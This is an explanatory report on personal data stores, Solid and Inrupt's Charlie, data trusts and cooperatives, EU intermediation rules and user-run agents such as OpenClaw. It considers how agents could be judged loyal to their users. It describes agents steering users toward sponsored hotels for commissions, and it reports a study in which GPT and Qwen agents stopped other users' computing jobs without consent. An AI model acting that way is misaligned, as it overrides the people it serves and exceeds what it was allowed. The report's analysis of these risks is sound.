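Another British company, digi.me, started in 2009 as SocialSafe, a program for backing up posts from social networks. It became an app that gathered a person's social, financial and health data, encrypted it and saved it in cloud storage the user chose. Other apps could then request access from the user. The company raised about £4 million in 2016, in a round led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, and in 2017 merged with Personal, an American company that had spent years trying to build a consumer data vault. None of digi.me, Mydex or the Hub of All Things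 became a mass-market product.

### Solid at the BBC and in Flanders

Berners-Lee and John Bruce launched Inrupt in 2018 to build a business on Solid. Inrupt raised $30 million in 2021. It sells server software to organisations, which then give pods to their customers or citizens.

The BBC tried offering personal data stores, called pods, in 2022. In its first demonstration, a user created a pod on the BBC's system and linked their BBC and Spotify accounts, and the pod collected some of their viewing and listening history from both. Neither company saw the other's data, according to downes.ca's *How The BBC Does Ethical Personalisation* (2022). Inrupt recounts a second project that combined pods with a way to watch programmes together online. *Data Portability Revisited* describes the BBC's work as a test with selected users, and the BBC doesn't seem to have published how many took part or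 whether their recommendations improved.

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, went much further. The Flemish government's *More privacy than ever* promised citizens a vault that could hold all their data and give them full control over who saw it. SolidLab, a Flemish research project on data vaults, received €7 million, according to IO+. In December 2022 the Flemish parliament voted unanimously to create a public company, now called Athumi, to run the vaults and other data services.

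Athumi launched in May 2023. Its *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024) describes the first live use of its pods, in which job applicants could share a certified copy of their diploma with the recruitment company Randstad. At the end of the year, Athumi was still exploring the next uses, such as proof of student enrolment and home energy certificates. It had €289,387 in revenue in 2023 and lost €4.3 million.

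The company has since grown quickly. It lost only €0.8 million in 2024 on turnover of €38.7 million, according to Companyweb's *Information about DNB*. Its chief executive and chief technology officer said in a presentation that it had connected 13,396 organisations and handled more than 23 million transactions by June 2026 (De Vidts and Van Den Brande, 2026, in *Sovereign Data Spaces*). They put its benefits at €86.8 million and its costs at €18.5 million.

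These figures are weak evidence about pods, because Athumi also runs data services for businesses and local authorities. In 2023 it counted 913,000 transactions. People planning to dig made 283,229 requests for maps of buried cables and pipes that year, which probably make up almost a third of the total. In January 2024 Athumi also took over the billing for its cable and property services, which probably explains most of the jump in turnover. Neither the 2023 report nor the 2026 presentation gives a number of pod users. The presentation calls pods "a powerful building block" but "not a silver bullet".

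Published accounts differ on how many people in Flanders were supposed to have a pod. *Data Portability Revisited* states that every Flemish citizen got one from birth, through the government's My Citizen Profile service. Inrupt, which supplied the software, wrote only that all citizens "will be able to" receive one as Flanders adds more uses. Athumi's reports fit Inrupt's account better.

In *SolidMonitor 2023* (2024), a survey of people in Flanders, 70% had a positive view of personal data vaults and half could see themselves using one. Neither figure had risen since the year before. Support was highest for health uses, such as more tailored medical advice. A third liked the housing example, and only a quarter liked each of the others.

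### Why so few people used them

Users have to put work into a personal data store before they benefit from it. Google Health users had to gather records that their hospital and pharmacy already held, and might not need them until they next fell ill. Stanford HAI calls the effort of adding data deliberately a "usability tax" and argues that systems that rely on users to do this can't grow. The developer who described his personal store for O'Reilly first built it as a folder of text files on a laptop, and concluded that his family, who use agents every day, would never maintain one.

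The clearest problem in Flanders was a lack of applications. Someone might send a diploma to a recruiter once every few years, which is too rare to make opening a pod a habit. The government's citizen app passed a million downloads in 2025, partly because the government had added the vouchers that people use to pay for household help, according to Digitaal Vlaanderen, the Flemish digital agency. The same population installed the same government's software when there was a regular reason to use it. Downloads don't prove regular use, and Athumi has published no comparable figure for pods.

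Many services also had no reason to connect. *Data Portability Revisited* argues that putting a store in the middle reduces the number of connections needed. If *n* services exchange data directly, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, so eighty services need 3,160. With a store in the middle, they need only eighty. But each company still has to want its own connection. Randstad did, because it doesn't have to check a copy of a diploma if the diploma is certified. A social network gains much less from helping people take their data elsewhere, and digi.me depended on getting data out of such companies.

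It is also hard to fund a store without giving someone a new reason to misuse it. Almost every scheme offered its store for free, so someone other than the user had to pay for it.

| Who pays | Example | What the payer or the store may want |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that receive data | Mydex, digi.me | The store earns more when people share more |
| The store's owner, from its other business | Google Health | The owner may close a store that doesn't help that business |
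| Research funders | The Hub of All Things, at first | The money stops when the project ends |
| A government | Athumi's early work on pods | Politicians want economic benefits they can point to |
| A company that serves the user | Inrupt's server software | The company wants to sell the user more of its own products |

Charging users for their data stores would remove most of these conflicts. But Google Health struggled to attract people even though it was free, so a subscription would probably have put off all but the most committed users.

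Finally, somebody has to keep the store secure, and the cost doesn't fall much when there are few users. The O'Reilly developer moved his files to a web server to reach them from his phone, and found he had made himself "its security team". He also had to handle backups and keep the server running, all for a single user. Athumi employs a data protection officer and a chief information security officer, commissions simulated attacks on its systems and in 2023 began adopting an international security standard. It can spread these costs over thousands of paying organisations, but a company that offered only personal stores would have to recover them from stores that people barely used.

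### Would wider use have given people more power?

In *Personal Information Management Systems* (2020), Heleen Janssen, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh argue that even a successful store would leave the imbalances of information and power between people and companies largely in place. They accept that stores can help people see and control how apps use their data. Some stores let an app run its calculations inside the store, so that only the result leaves. But people must still judge each request, and the companies making the requests know far more about what the data reveal. Companies can also go on collecting data by other means.

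The Flemish diploma service illustrates this argument. The applicant decides whether to share the diploma and for how long, but Randstad decides whether an application without it can proceed, so an applicant who wants the job will press "agree". The service saves both sides time and lets the applicant reveal only the document needed, but it doesn't make the applicant any harder to replace.

An agent's user is in a similar position. If an operator refuses to plan a trip without access to the whole calendar, the user can share it or go without the help. A personal data store makes the choice clearer but doesn't improve the options. One person's refusal has almost no effect on the operator, so some reformers would prefer that trusts or cooperatives negotiate for many people together.

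*Data Portability Revisited*, by Mark Fenwick, Michael Fertik, Paulius Jurcys and Timo Minssen, shares some of this scepticism about pods but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It classes Inrupt's pods as "enterprise-centric" and argues that organisations use them mainly to combine what they know about their customers, and can access the data by default. Large companies also tend to set the formats.

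Fenwick and his co-authors propose a "human-centric" arrangement instead, in which a private space would gather data from a person's phone, watch and online accounts, and apps would run inside it. Nobody else could see the data unless the user chose to share it. They expect developers to welcome this because they would no longer have to store and clean the data, and privacy law would burden them less. They also want the law to treat portability as a fundamental right. Of the co-authors, Jurcys co-founded Prifina, which builds this kind of system, and Fertik runs a venture capital firm, so at least one of them has a commercial interest in the proposal.

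Their design partly answers the objection about information. An app inside the traveller's private space could compare hotels against past trips and bank statements without showing either to anyone. But it would still need a list of rooms from a booking site, which decides what to include, and the hotel would still learn the traveller's name and dates. The app could also favour a sponsor, and running it beside the traveller's data wouldn't prevent that. It would prevent the app from sending the data elsewhere only if the private space controlled the app's outgoing traffic.

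The article also suggests that people give away data they claim to value partly because they lack practical tools for controlling it. That can't be the whole explanation, since people have had free tools for years and mostly ignored them. Fenwick and his co-authors could fairly reply that the earlier tools did little except store data, and that an AI agent would give people a way to use it.

### Charlie, the agent that works for Bob

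Berners-Lee has been making that argument for longer than most. His short story *Charlie works for Bob* (Berners-Lee, 2017) describes a man, Bob, who is fed up with assistants that work for other people. Bob gets an AI called Charlie and gives it much more data than he would give another AI, because Charlie works for him. In the story, Charlie is loyal before Bob shares his data, so holding the data isn't what makes Charlie loyal.

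Inrupt has spent years trying to turn the story into a product. Berners-Lee was already talking about Charlie in public in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In 2025 he published a demonstration of Charlie using a person's exercise data to recommend running shoes, according to Tech Times' *Charlie AI Assistant Puts Users First* (2026). In June 2026 Inrupt was still working to create the assistant, according to an AFP report in New Vision, *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026). Inrupt's *Meet Charlie* says Charlie will "soon" be available through organisations that people already trust. Bruce, Inrupt's chief executive, has called it "already built", but as of July 2026 the company had not named any organisation that offered it to the public.

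Charlie would sit between the user and an ordinary chatbot. When the user asks a question, Charlie takes the relevant facts from their vault, removes anything that identifies the user and replaces other personal details with similar but false ones. It then shows the user what it plans to send and asks for consent. It can also recommend which AI service to use. An outside model such as ChatGPT or Claude writes the answer. Inrupt hasn't said which model makes Charlie's own decisions.

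The false details have attracted the most attention. Inrupt's *The feature that makes Charlie "the most interesting thing in tech"* (2026) quotes Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, describing a trade-off between privacy and the quality of the answer. For the hotel search, Charlie could change the traveller's name, age and employer without making the answer worse. It couldn't change the dates or the venue without finding the wrong room, and once the traveller wants to book, the hotel needs a real name. False details therefore work better when the user wants advice than when the agent has to act. They also wouldn't stop the outside model from favouring a sponsor, because models did that in the flight experiments without any information about who the user was.

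### Who Charlie would work for

Inrupt plans to offer Charlie through banks, phone companies and retailers rather than directly to consumers, and it asks these companies to become partners. Inrupt hasn't published a price. Under this arrangement, customers control consent but not the vault, which the institution controls.

Bruce (2026), in *Charlie*, says the agent works for both "the bank and the consumer," whereas the earlier Charlie worked only for Bob. The bank would get a new way to reach its customers and the right to ask for "rich, current" data about them. Inrupt's *Write the next chapter of the World Wide Web* similarly promises an AI that acts in the best interests of both organisations and their customers.

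A bank and its customer often want the same thing, such as preventing fraud, but their interests can conflict when the traveller asks Charlie how to pay for the $180 room. The bank earns more if the traveller uses its credit card and pays it off slowly, and less if the traveller uses a rival's card that charges no foreign transaction fee. A bank's agent would have little reason to favour one hotel over another, but more reason than a booking site's agent to favour one loan over another. Moving the vault from an AI company to a bank therefore changes which tasks the user should worry about.

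Bruce defends this by saying that people already trust their bank with their money and that Inrupt can't see the data passing through Charlie. A bank may be more careful than a start-up, because it could lose customers who often stay for decades, and regulators can punish it for mistreating them. In the Flemish survey, though, trust in banks and insurers as providers of data vaults had fallen slightly, and people trusted hospitals and other healthcare providers most.

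The software beneath Charlie also gives the institution some control over other agents. *ESS Version 3.0* (Devendran, 2026) describes how AI agents can use MCP to reach the vaults on Inrupt's server. An outside agent needs the customer's permission, but the company that runs the server decides which agents are allowed to interact with customer data, and Inrupt expects that company to build the agent into its own software. A traveller whose data are in a bank's vault might not be able to share them with an independent agent that compares banks.

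Devendran begins the case for the software by citing Amazon's estimate that its AI shopping recommendations produced an extra $12 billion in purchases in a year. Some of those purchases may have suited the buyers well, but a company that buys the software to get similar results will judge it by how much customers spend.

### Are agents creating the missing demand?

The O'Reilly essay argues that Solid and similar projects never had mainstream demand, but that agents are now creating it. An assistant needs to know a lot about its user, and every company keeps that knowledge to itself, so ordinary people now have a reason to want a store of their own. Stanford HAI argues that such stores are also more feasible now, because people can state preferences in ordinary language and an agent that works across many applications makes a shared record more valuable.

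Agents do help with two of the old problems. The user no longer has to type everything in, because an agent can propose entries as it works. The shortage of applications also matters less, because one agent can use the same record to book a hotel, compare phone contracts and fill in a form, while a diploma pod offered only one of these uses.

So far, people have mostly given their data directly to the companies that run the agents. More than 10 million people set up Muse within six weeks, whereas Inrupt had yet to name any organisation offering Charlie. In May 2026 OpenAI launched a service with Plaid, which connects bank accounts to apps, so that ChatGPT users could get help with their finances. People want an assistant that knows them, but they haven't shown that they want a separate place to keep what it knows, and they have much less practical need for one when the operator can read their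 accounts directly.

The O'Reilly developer had a similar outcome. After trying a laptop and a web server, he moved his store into Apple's iCloud, which already holds his contacts and calendar and synchronises his devices. He argues that most people will find it easiest to keep their context with Apple, Google or Microsoft. He would protect them from lock-in by letting them export everything as text files. This is a sensible way to reduce the work of running and securing a store, but it leaves the store with a platform company that may also run an agent.

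His strongest evidence of demand comes from products that people don't think of as data stores. Bear, a note-taking app, now lets agents on the user's device read notes through MCP, and the user can include or exclude notes by tag. Craft lets users choose which documents an agent can read or change. People already put their notes in these apps for their own reasons, an advantage that pods never had. The apps don't yet record which entries came from an agent in the way the developer thinks a lasting store should.

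Solid's developers are trying to catch up. Solid has announced Solid26, the first release to bundle its specifications, and presents AI as one of the uses. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has been drafting a plan to increase adoption, according to *2026 Roadmap for the Solid CG*. Much basic work remains. In *A consumer personal-AI built on Solid*, an independent developer describes connecting his assistant to a standard Solid server for the first time. The assistant crashed because the server returned data in a form that his own software never produced. He fixed the bug, but a common standard is meant to prevent such problems.

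In another forum discussion, *Maintaining LLM conversations in Solid*, a contributor liked the story about Charlie but knew of nobody building such an agent on Solid, except perhaps Inrupt. The contributor doubted that Inrupt's data wallets counted as Solid. This is only one person's opinion, but it matters to users because a customer who leaves a bank may have trouble taking their vault along if it doesn't work with other Solid software.

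Agents also make companies more reluctant to hand over data, which was already an obstacle. A social network in 2016 lost little if someone copied their old posts into digi.me, but an agent operator in 2026 that hands over its memory of a customer gives a rival much of what the rival needs to replace the operator.

### What the schemes measured

None of these schemes seems to have published a measure of loyalty. Google judged its store by how many people used it. Athumi counts organisations and transactions and estimates economic benefits, while *SolidMonitor* surveys attitudes to privacy and vaults. Bruce says Charlie will give AI companies nothing they can use to profile or track a person, but he offers no test results, and a test of that claim would measure privacy rather than loyalty.

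Most of these stores only delivered data, so there was little loyalty to measure. The Flemish pod, for example, sends a user's diploma to the recruiter Randstad but doesn't choose which jobs to show. The pod had no part in what Randstad did next, which could help or hurt the user.

Stanford HAI proposes tests for the memory systems that will supply agents with information. The tests would measure how much the memory helps with a task, whether it releases too much, whether it stays accurate over time, how easily people can repair it and how well it resists attack. An agent could do well on all of these and still steer its user. For example, it might receive only the venue, the dates and the wish for a quiet room, record them accurately, resist every planted instruction and then book the $205 hotel for the $12 commission.

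A bank that launched Charlie could test for this quite cheaply. It could write a few hundred questions about cards, loans and savings where a rival's product was clearly better, and count how often Charlie recommended it. It could then repeat the questions with the customer's vault disconnected to see whether the personal data had made the advice more loyal or only more persuasive.

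## Can data trusts and cooperatives make agents serve their members?

A bank has little reason to publish a test showing that its own agent hides better loans from customers. One customer can't make it do so, but an organisation representing a million customers might be able to. An operator can learn a lot about someone who shares nothing by studying similar people. Such an organisation could also work on this problem, which a personal data store can't solve.

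### What other people's data reveal

Suppose Ana and Ben go to the same conferences and have similar taste in hotels. Ana shares her records with an operator, but Ben keeps his in a personal store and doesn't let any operator see them. If the operator learns that Ana never questions a $205 room, it can guess that Ben won't either.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, worked out what this does to the price of data. In their model, a platform buys data to predict something about each user, such as what they would pay for a room. The payment can be a free service instead of cash. Each user puts a value on privacy, *v*, and sells only if the price covers the privacy that selling costs them. In the simplest case there are two users with equally noisy data, and the correlation between the things the platform wants to predict is *ρ*. A user who sells alone gets *v*/2.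 If both sell, each gets

*p* = *v*(2 − *ρ*²)² / (2(4 − *ρ*²))

Let *ρ*² be 0.8, which makes Ana and Ben very alike. Suppose a perfect prediction about either of them is worth $100 to the operator, and each would pay $100 to prevent one.

| Who sells | Uncertainty about Ana removed | Uncertainty about Ben removed | Price of Ana's data | Price of Ben's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | – | – |
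| Only Ana | 50% | 40% | $50 | – |
| Both | 62.5% | 62.5% | $22.50 | $22.50 |

When only Ana sells, the operator removes 40% of its uncertainty about Ben. Ben's data would remove only another 22.5 percentage points, so he would accept $22.50 for it. Once Ben sells, Ana would accept $22.50 for the same reason. The operator therefore pays $45 for both sets of data, less than the $50 it would have paid for Ana's alone.

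Now suppose Ana and Ben each value their privacy at $200. The prices double to $45, and the operator pays $90 for information worth $125 to it. Ana and Ben each lose $125 of privacy and receive $45, which leaves them $80 worse off. Refusing alone wouldn't help Ben, because he would still lose $80 of privacy through Ana's data and would get no payment. If both refused, neither would lose anything, and neither would want to sell alone for $45, since the seller would lose $100 of privacy. Each just needs to be confident that the other will refuse, and an organisation could provide that confidence.

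Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. They suggest that a third party could process each person's data before passing it on, removing whatever would reveal something about other people. A data trust could be that third party.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, added a seller who uses the data to set prices. A company that collects data for the seller has to compensate each consumer only for the harm caused by that consumer's own disclosure. As the number of consumers grows, each person's data adds less to what the company can learn from everyone else's, so the gap between what the data are worth and what people get for them widens. If the consumers are alike, the company even prefers to collect the data anonymously. Removing one person's name from their records therefore wouldn't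 do much to protect others like them.

Other people's data can also help. Bergemann and colleagues point out that consumers learn about their own preferences from other people's experiences, as when an agent has data showing that earlier guests found a hotel noisy. A good trust would share some data and withhold the rest.

Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how much agents' operators learn this way. Real travellers are rarely as alike as Ana and Ben, but an operator can compare Ben with millions of people.

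### How trusts and cooperatives work

Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, proposed that people pool their legal rights over their data, such as the rights to obtain, move and erase it. The data could stay where it is, including in a personal data store. Trustees would use the rights on the members' behalf, following each trust's terms. One trust might favour medical research, another might try to earn money for its members, and a third might share as little as possible. People could switch trusts if their preferences changed.

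The trustees would owe members undivided loyalty. They could take a fee, but they couldn't otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If a member sued, the trustees would have to show that they had acted loyally and prudently. Delacroix and Lawrence think a company that profits from users' data can't be the trustee, because it also has to serve its shareholders.

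In a data cooperative, members usually have one vote each, regardless of how much data they contribute. The board they elect generally owes its duties to the cooperative as a whole, so a member on the losing side of a vote has fewer legal options than a trust's beneficiary. The details depend on the country and the organisation's rules. A trust can also require its trustees to consult beneficiaries.

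| | Data trust | Data cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how to use the data? | Trustees, within the terms of the trust | Members and the board they elect |
| Who can sue if the managers act badly? | Any beneficiary | Often the cooperative itself; members in narrower cases |
| Who can vote? | Only those the terms give a vote | Every member |
| How does someone leave? | By moving their rights to another trust or taking them back | By resigning and withdrawing their data |

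Leaving a data trust or cooperative can be complicated. A home device may record a whole family, and Delacroix and Lawrence note that each trust would need a rule for separating one person's data from everyone else's.

European law also limits what data trusts can do. According to Delacroix and Lawrence, the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit to complain or go to court for them, but doesn't provide for handing a trustee their rights to obtain, move or erase data. They want legislators to change this, and companies to answer such requests within milliseconds instead of the month the law allows. Because people in the EU can't sign away their data rights, a member who disagreed with a boycott could still share their data with the operator. This protects members from a bad trust, but also makes it harder for a good one to promise that all its members will keep to a boycott.

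### What members could demand of an operator

A trust or cooperative could begin by setting terms of use. These might let an operator read members' travel records only to book trips, and forbid it from training models on the records or taking commissions that vary between hotels.

The second demand would be an audit. A contract could require the operator to run the same requests with and without its commercial instructions while the trust's auditor watches. Outside testers can't make this comparison. Detecting a modest bias would take roughly 1,600 answers of each kind, which is a lot for one traveller but very little for an organisation with a million members. The trust could also check a sample of members' real bookings to see whether the agent left out cheaper rooms.

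Finally, members could withdraw together. Withdrawing their data would give them limited leverage, because of the same spillovers that weaken individual control. If Ben withdraws his data while Ana stays, the operator can still make predictions about him, though less accurate ones. Withdrawing the data of a million randomly chosen members would probably do little harm to an operator with a hundred million other users. A trust that represented nearly everyone who travels to conferences would have more leverage, because the operator would have fewer similar people to learn from.

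A stronger threat is that members will take their business elsewhere. Suppose a million members each make four bookings a year, and the operator earns $12 by steering each booking, or $48 million in total. Suppose also that an audit has a 50% chance of catching the steering, that half the members would leave if it did, and that each is worth $600 in future profit. Steering would then cost the operator an expected $150 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that an organisation helps most by making steering more likely to be caught, since a lone traveller who might notice one bad booking in fifty poses almost no threat.

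The organisation needs no data to use these powers, apart from the bookings it checks. A consumer group that recommended agents and could persuade its members to switch would have much of the same influence.

The organisation could also run the agent itself. Consumer Reports imagines a trusted organisation as the operator and lists five things that would make its agent loyal by design. The first is governance, meaning the rules and bylaws that keep the organisation focused on consumers' interests. The other four are data handling, the agent's instructions and tools, its communication with other agents, and how it verifies identity and makes payments. Having the organisation run the agent would remove an outside operator's commercial interest, but the organisation would need enough money to compete with Muse and Dots, and would probably still rent its model from an AI company.

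### What happened when people tried

No trust or cooperative seems to have negotiated terms for a personal AI agent yet. The closest precedents are schemes that managed other kinds of data.

| Scheme | Who took part | Who paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk Labs' data trust, Toronto | Nobody joined; it would have covered anyone in the district | Fees from organisations collecting data, under the plan | Dropped in 2019, before it began |
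| Data Trusts Initiative pilots, UK | Patients, families in a birth study and residents of a Devon town | A philanthropic foundation | Explored the idea, but don't seem to have produced a trust that bargains for a large membership |
| MIDATA, Switzerland | People with health data, some of whom became voting members | Research projects and grants | Supplied data to medical studies |
| Driver's Seat, US | Ride-hailing and delivery drivers | Outside funders and buyers of its analysis | Seems to have closed |
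| Permission Slip, US | Consumers who used the app | Consumer Reports | Sent legal requests to companies for its users |

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a neighbourhood full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. In 2018 it proposed that an independent trust should approve data collection in public spaces. The trust's main weakness was that the company it was supposed to restrain had designed it. It also wasn't a trust in the legal sense, and people walking down a street couldn't have joined or left it. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner who was advising the company, resigned when she learned that other companies wouldn't have to remove identifying details at the point of collection. In October 2019 Sidewalk agreed to leave data governance to public bodies, and in May 2020 it abandoned the project, citing economic uncertainty.

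The Data Trusts Initiative (DTI), which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to set up, started with communities instead. DTI (2021) described trusts as a way for individuals to influence the terms on which others use data about them. One of its three pilots looked at medical records, after more than a million people in England had opted out of a government plan to collect records from their family doctors. A trust might have given these patients an option between sharing on the government's terms and refusing. But the pilots had to work without a law that lets trustees exercise people's data rights.

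MIDATA, founded in 2015, has lasted longer. People open an account for their health data and decide which studies can use the data. They can also join the cooperative and vote. MIDATA doesn't pay them. In its best-known project, people with hay fever recorded their symptoms in an app and contributed to a map of pollen allergies. MIDATA probably survived because researchers needed a trusted way to recruit patients and could pay for it out of their study budgets. An operator has much less reason to cooperate with a group trying to ban its commissions.

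Driver's Seat, a cooperative founded in 2019, is a case closer to a conflict over loyalty, because companies such as Uber know far more than their drivers about how the apps assign work and pay. The cooperative's app collected drivers' data and showed them what they earned per hour after expenses. It planned to sell analysis of the pooled data to city agencies and share any profit with the drivers. The app was useful to drivers from the first day, which few personal data stores managed. But cities buy such analysis only occasionally, and drivers come and go, so the income was probably too small and irregular to sustain the app.

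Permission Slip is the nearest of the five to a loyal agent. Consumer Reports launched it widely in 2023. A user picks a company in the app, and Consumer Reports then tells that company to stop selling the user's data or to delete it. It can do this because California law lets people appoint someone to make such requests and obliges companies to respond. Permission Slip worked without users pooling their data or voting on what to demand, because its requests had legal force and an established non-profit could offer it free. No comparable law obliges an operator to reveal its commissions to a user's representative.

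### Europe's rules for neutral intermediaries

The EU tried to make such organisations easier to trust with its *Data Governance Act* (2022), which regulates companies and other bodies that connect people who have data with those who want to use it. Hannes Snellman's *Requirements applicable to data intermediation services* lists data cooperatives and services that help people exercise their GDPR rights among the services the Act covers.

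The main conditions are in Article 12, which appears in Prighter's *Requirements applicable to Data intermediation services*. An intermediary can use the data only to make them available to data users, not for its own purposes. It must run the service through a separate legal entity and can't offer better terms to people who buy its other services. When it helps people exercise their rights, it must act in their best interests. The Spanish government's *Data intermediation services providers* adds that intermediaries must notify a national authority, which supervises them, and can ask it to confirm that they comply.

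These rules would stop an operator from setting up a data trust and using its records to sell hotel rooms. But an intermediary that complies with them could still pass a traveller's records to an agent that steers the traveller's choices. The separation rule also seems to require a cooperative to put its agent and its data service in different legal entities, which would add costs for a small organisation.

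*Data Intermediation Services*, by the web analytics company SealMetrics, reports that only 27 organisations have signed up, compared with the 100 to 150 that policymakers expected, and attributes the shortfall to the burden of compulsory registration. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would replace compulsory registration with a voluntary label and drop the requirement for a separate legal entity. It would also move the rules into another law, the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

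EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes the package. It objects that the Commission never established why so few people and companies used the existing schemes, and that most data sharing happens in other ways. Few people used personal data stores even before these rules existed, which supports that objection. Cutting paperwork may therefore produce more intermediaries without attracting many more members. Dropping the separate-entity requirement would equally help cooperatives that want to run their own agents and platform companies that want to run intermediaries.

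The changes aren't law yet. In June, two committees of the European Parliament produced a joint draft report that included new rules on intermediaries (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White expects negotiations with the Parliament to follow (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). But the Parliament has paused its own talks because of splits within its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

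### When the organisation fails its members

An organisation created to restrain operators may come to depend on them for money. If a trust gets most of its income from one agent company, its trustees have a reason to avoid disputes with that company, even if none of them personally profits. Membership fees would prevent this dependence, but people who won't pay for a personal data store may not pay for a trust either.

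Low participation makes this worse. Delacroix and Lawrence expect little interest at first, because most people don't know how much data companies collect about them. They worry that trusts will mainly help those who already understand the issue. They consider enrolling everyone in a publicly funded trust by default, as some countries do with pensions, and regularly reminding people that they can leave or switch. That would add members quickly, but many might not pay attention to how the trust is run. If only 2% of a cooperative's million members vote, a majority of 10,001 can decide what happens to everyone's data.

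Members can also want different things. Suppose a cooperative runs its own travel agent for 1,000 members, of whom 200 travel and make four bookings a year each. Someone proposes that the agent always book the $205 room instead of the $180 one, collect the $12 commission on each booking and share the money equally among all members. Each member would receive $9.60 a year, but each traveller would pay an extra $100. The 800 members who never travel would gain, and they could pass the proposal even if it needed a two-thirds majority. The agent would then steer its users for the benefit of its owners, just as a company's agent might. Trustees have to treat beneficiaries impartially, so travellers in a trust would have a better chance of stopping this in court.

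Letting people choose between many trusts, as Delacroix and Lawrence suggest, would reduce these conflicts. The travellers could join a trust that bans commissions. But having many trusts also divides the members' bargaining power. If Ana's trust sells her data cheaply, the operator learns about Ben too, even though his trust refuses to sell. The two trusts face the same problem Ana and Ben faced as individuals.

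### Separate agents or one shared agent?

Even if every member had a loyal agent, the agents might serve them badly as a group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios where several people's requests competed for something limited. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for getting code into a release, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of users shared a food order or a booking. In some runs, each user had an agent, and the agents could message each other. In others, a single agent served everyone. These are the results for two Claude models:

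| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | Value of released code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen on time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

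In the group orders and bookings, the researchers checked whether the result respected one user's particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The shared agent met such requests about twice as often as separate agents for each user did. This matters for loyalty because it measures how well the agents served an individual rather than the group as a whole.

The separate agents failed more through inaction and mistakes than by fighting too hard for their users. With the computing budget, many did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it completed the order before the message reached its context. Agents also overrode each other's changes and made claims about people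 without evidence.

Paliskara and colleagues found that fairly simple changes helped. At the clinic, three instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the shared agent. For group orders, the researchers reran failed cases but blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then respected the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. People may therefore be able to keep their own agents if the shared service has good rules. But the right rule varied by task. Giving one agent control of the checkout hardly helped with group orders, while adding a lead agent helped a lot with the computing budget.

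The experiment involved no sponsors, data trusts or operators with something to gain, and its scenarios were designed to allow useful compromises. It is therefore evidence about coordination, but not about whether shared ownership makes an agent loyal. A shared agent also needs to see everyone's requests, so its operator would know what every member wanted and could steer all of them at once. That makes the choice of operator more important, and a trust or cooperative would be a better candidate than a company that takes commissions.

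Some results also show a conflict between the group's interests and the individual's. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher scores, but a user whose job was stopped would probably not consider the result a success. In the release queue, not all the code could be released in time, so the best plan always left someone out. An agent that insisted on its user's place could make everyone else worse off, but giving it up might seem disloyal.

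A cooperative could reduce this conflict by letting members agree on priorities before anyone knows who will come last. A member might accept losing a place this week in return for a system that usually finishes more of everyone's work. Their agent could then give up the place without being disloyal, as long as the other members' agents followed the same rule.

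## What changes when the whole agent runs under the user's control?

A cooperative that runs an agent for its members is still an operator, and a majority can outvote any one member. A person who wants no outside operator can run the agent's software on their own computer and write its instructions. The agent then takes no instructions from anyone who collects the $12 commission on the $205 room. But the user also becomes responsible for keeping the agent secure, and usually still rents the model from an AI company.

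### How OpenClaw uses its files

OpenClaw is the best-known program of this kind. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025, and it got its current name two months later. It runs continuously on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine. Users message it through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and it can read files, browse the web and run commands.

The agent's instructions and memory are text files in one folder, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes:

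| File | What it holds | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Rules, priorities and how to use memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's stable preferences and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions, but not group chats |
| Daily logs | Detailed notes, one file per day | When the agent looks something up |

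According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the program copies the main files into the system prompt at the start of a session, so the model gets them with the user's first request. Nous Research's *Context Files* describes a similar file in Hermes Agent, OpenClaw's main rival. The operator of a company's agent writes the system prompt and usually keeps it hidden.

The traveller could add a rule telling the agent to list every suitable room in a neutral table before choosing. Maier and colleagues tested a similar request, but it might work less well as one rule among dozens. The program also shortens any file longer than 20,000 characters, so a rule in a very long file may never reach the model. The user can run a command to see whether a file has been shortened.

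Users can open these files in any text editor, and can read or change the program because its code is public. The agent also edits the files, which is how it remembers new things. OpenClaw's developers recommend keeping the folder under version control, which records changes, so the traveller could find out roughly when "prefers expensive hotels" appeared. They suggest backing it up to a private repository on a site such as GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

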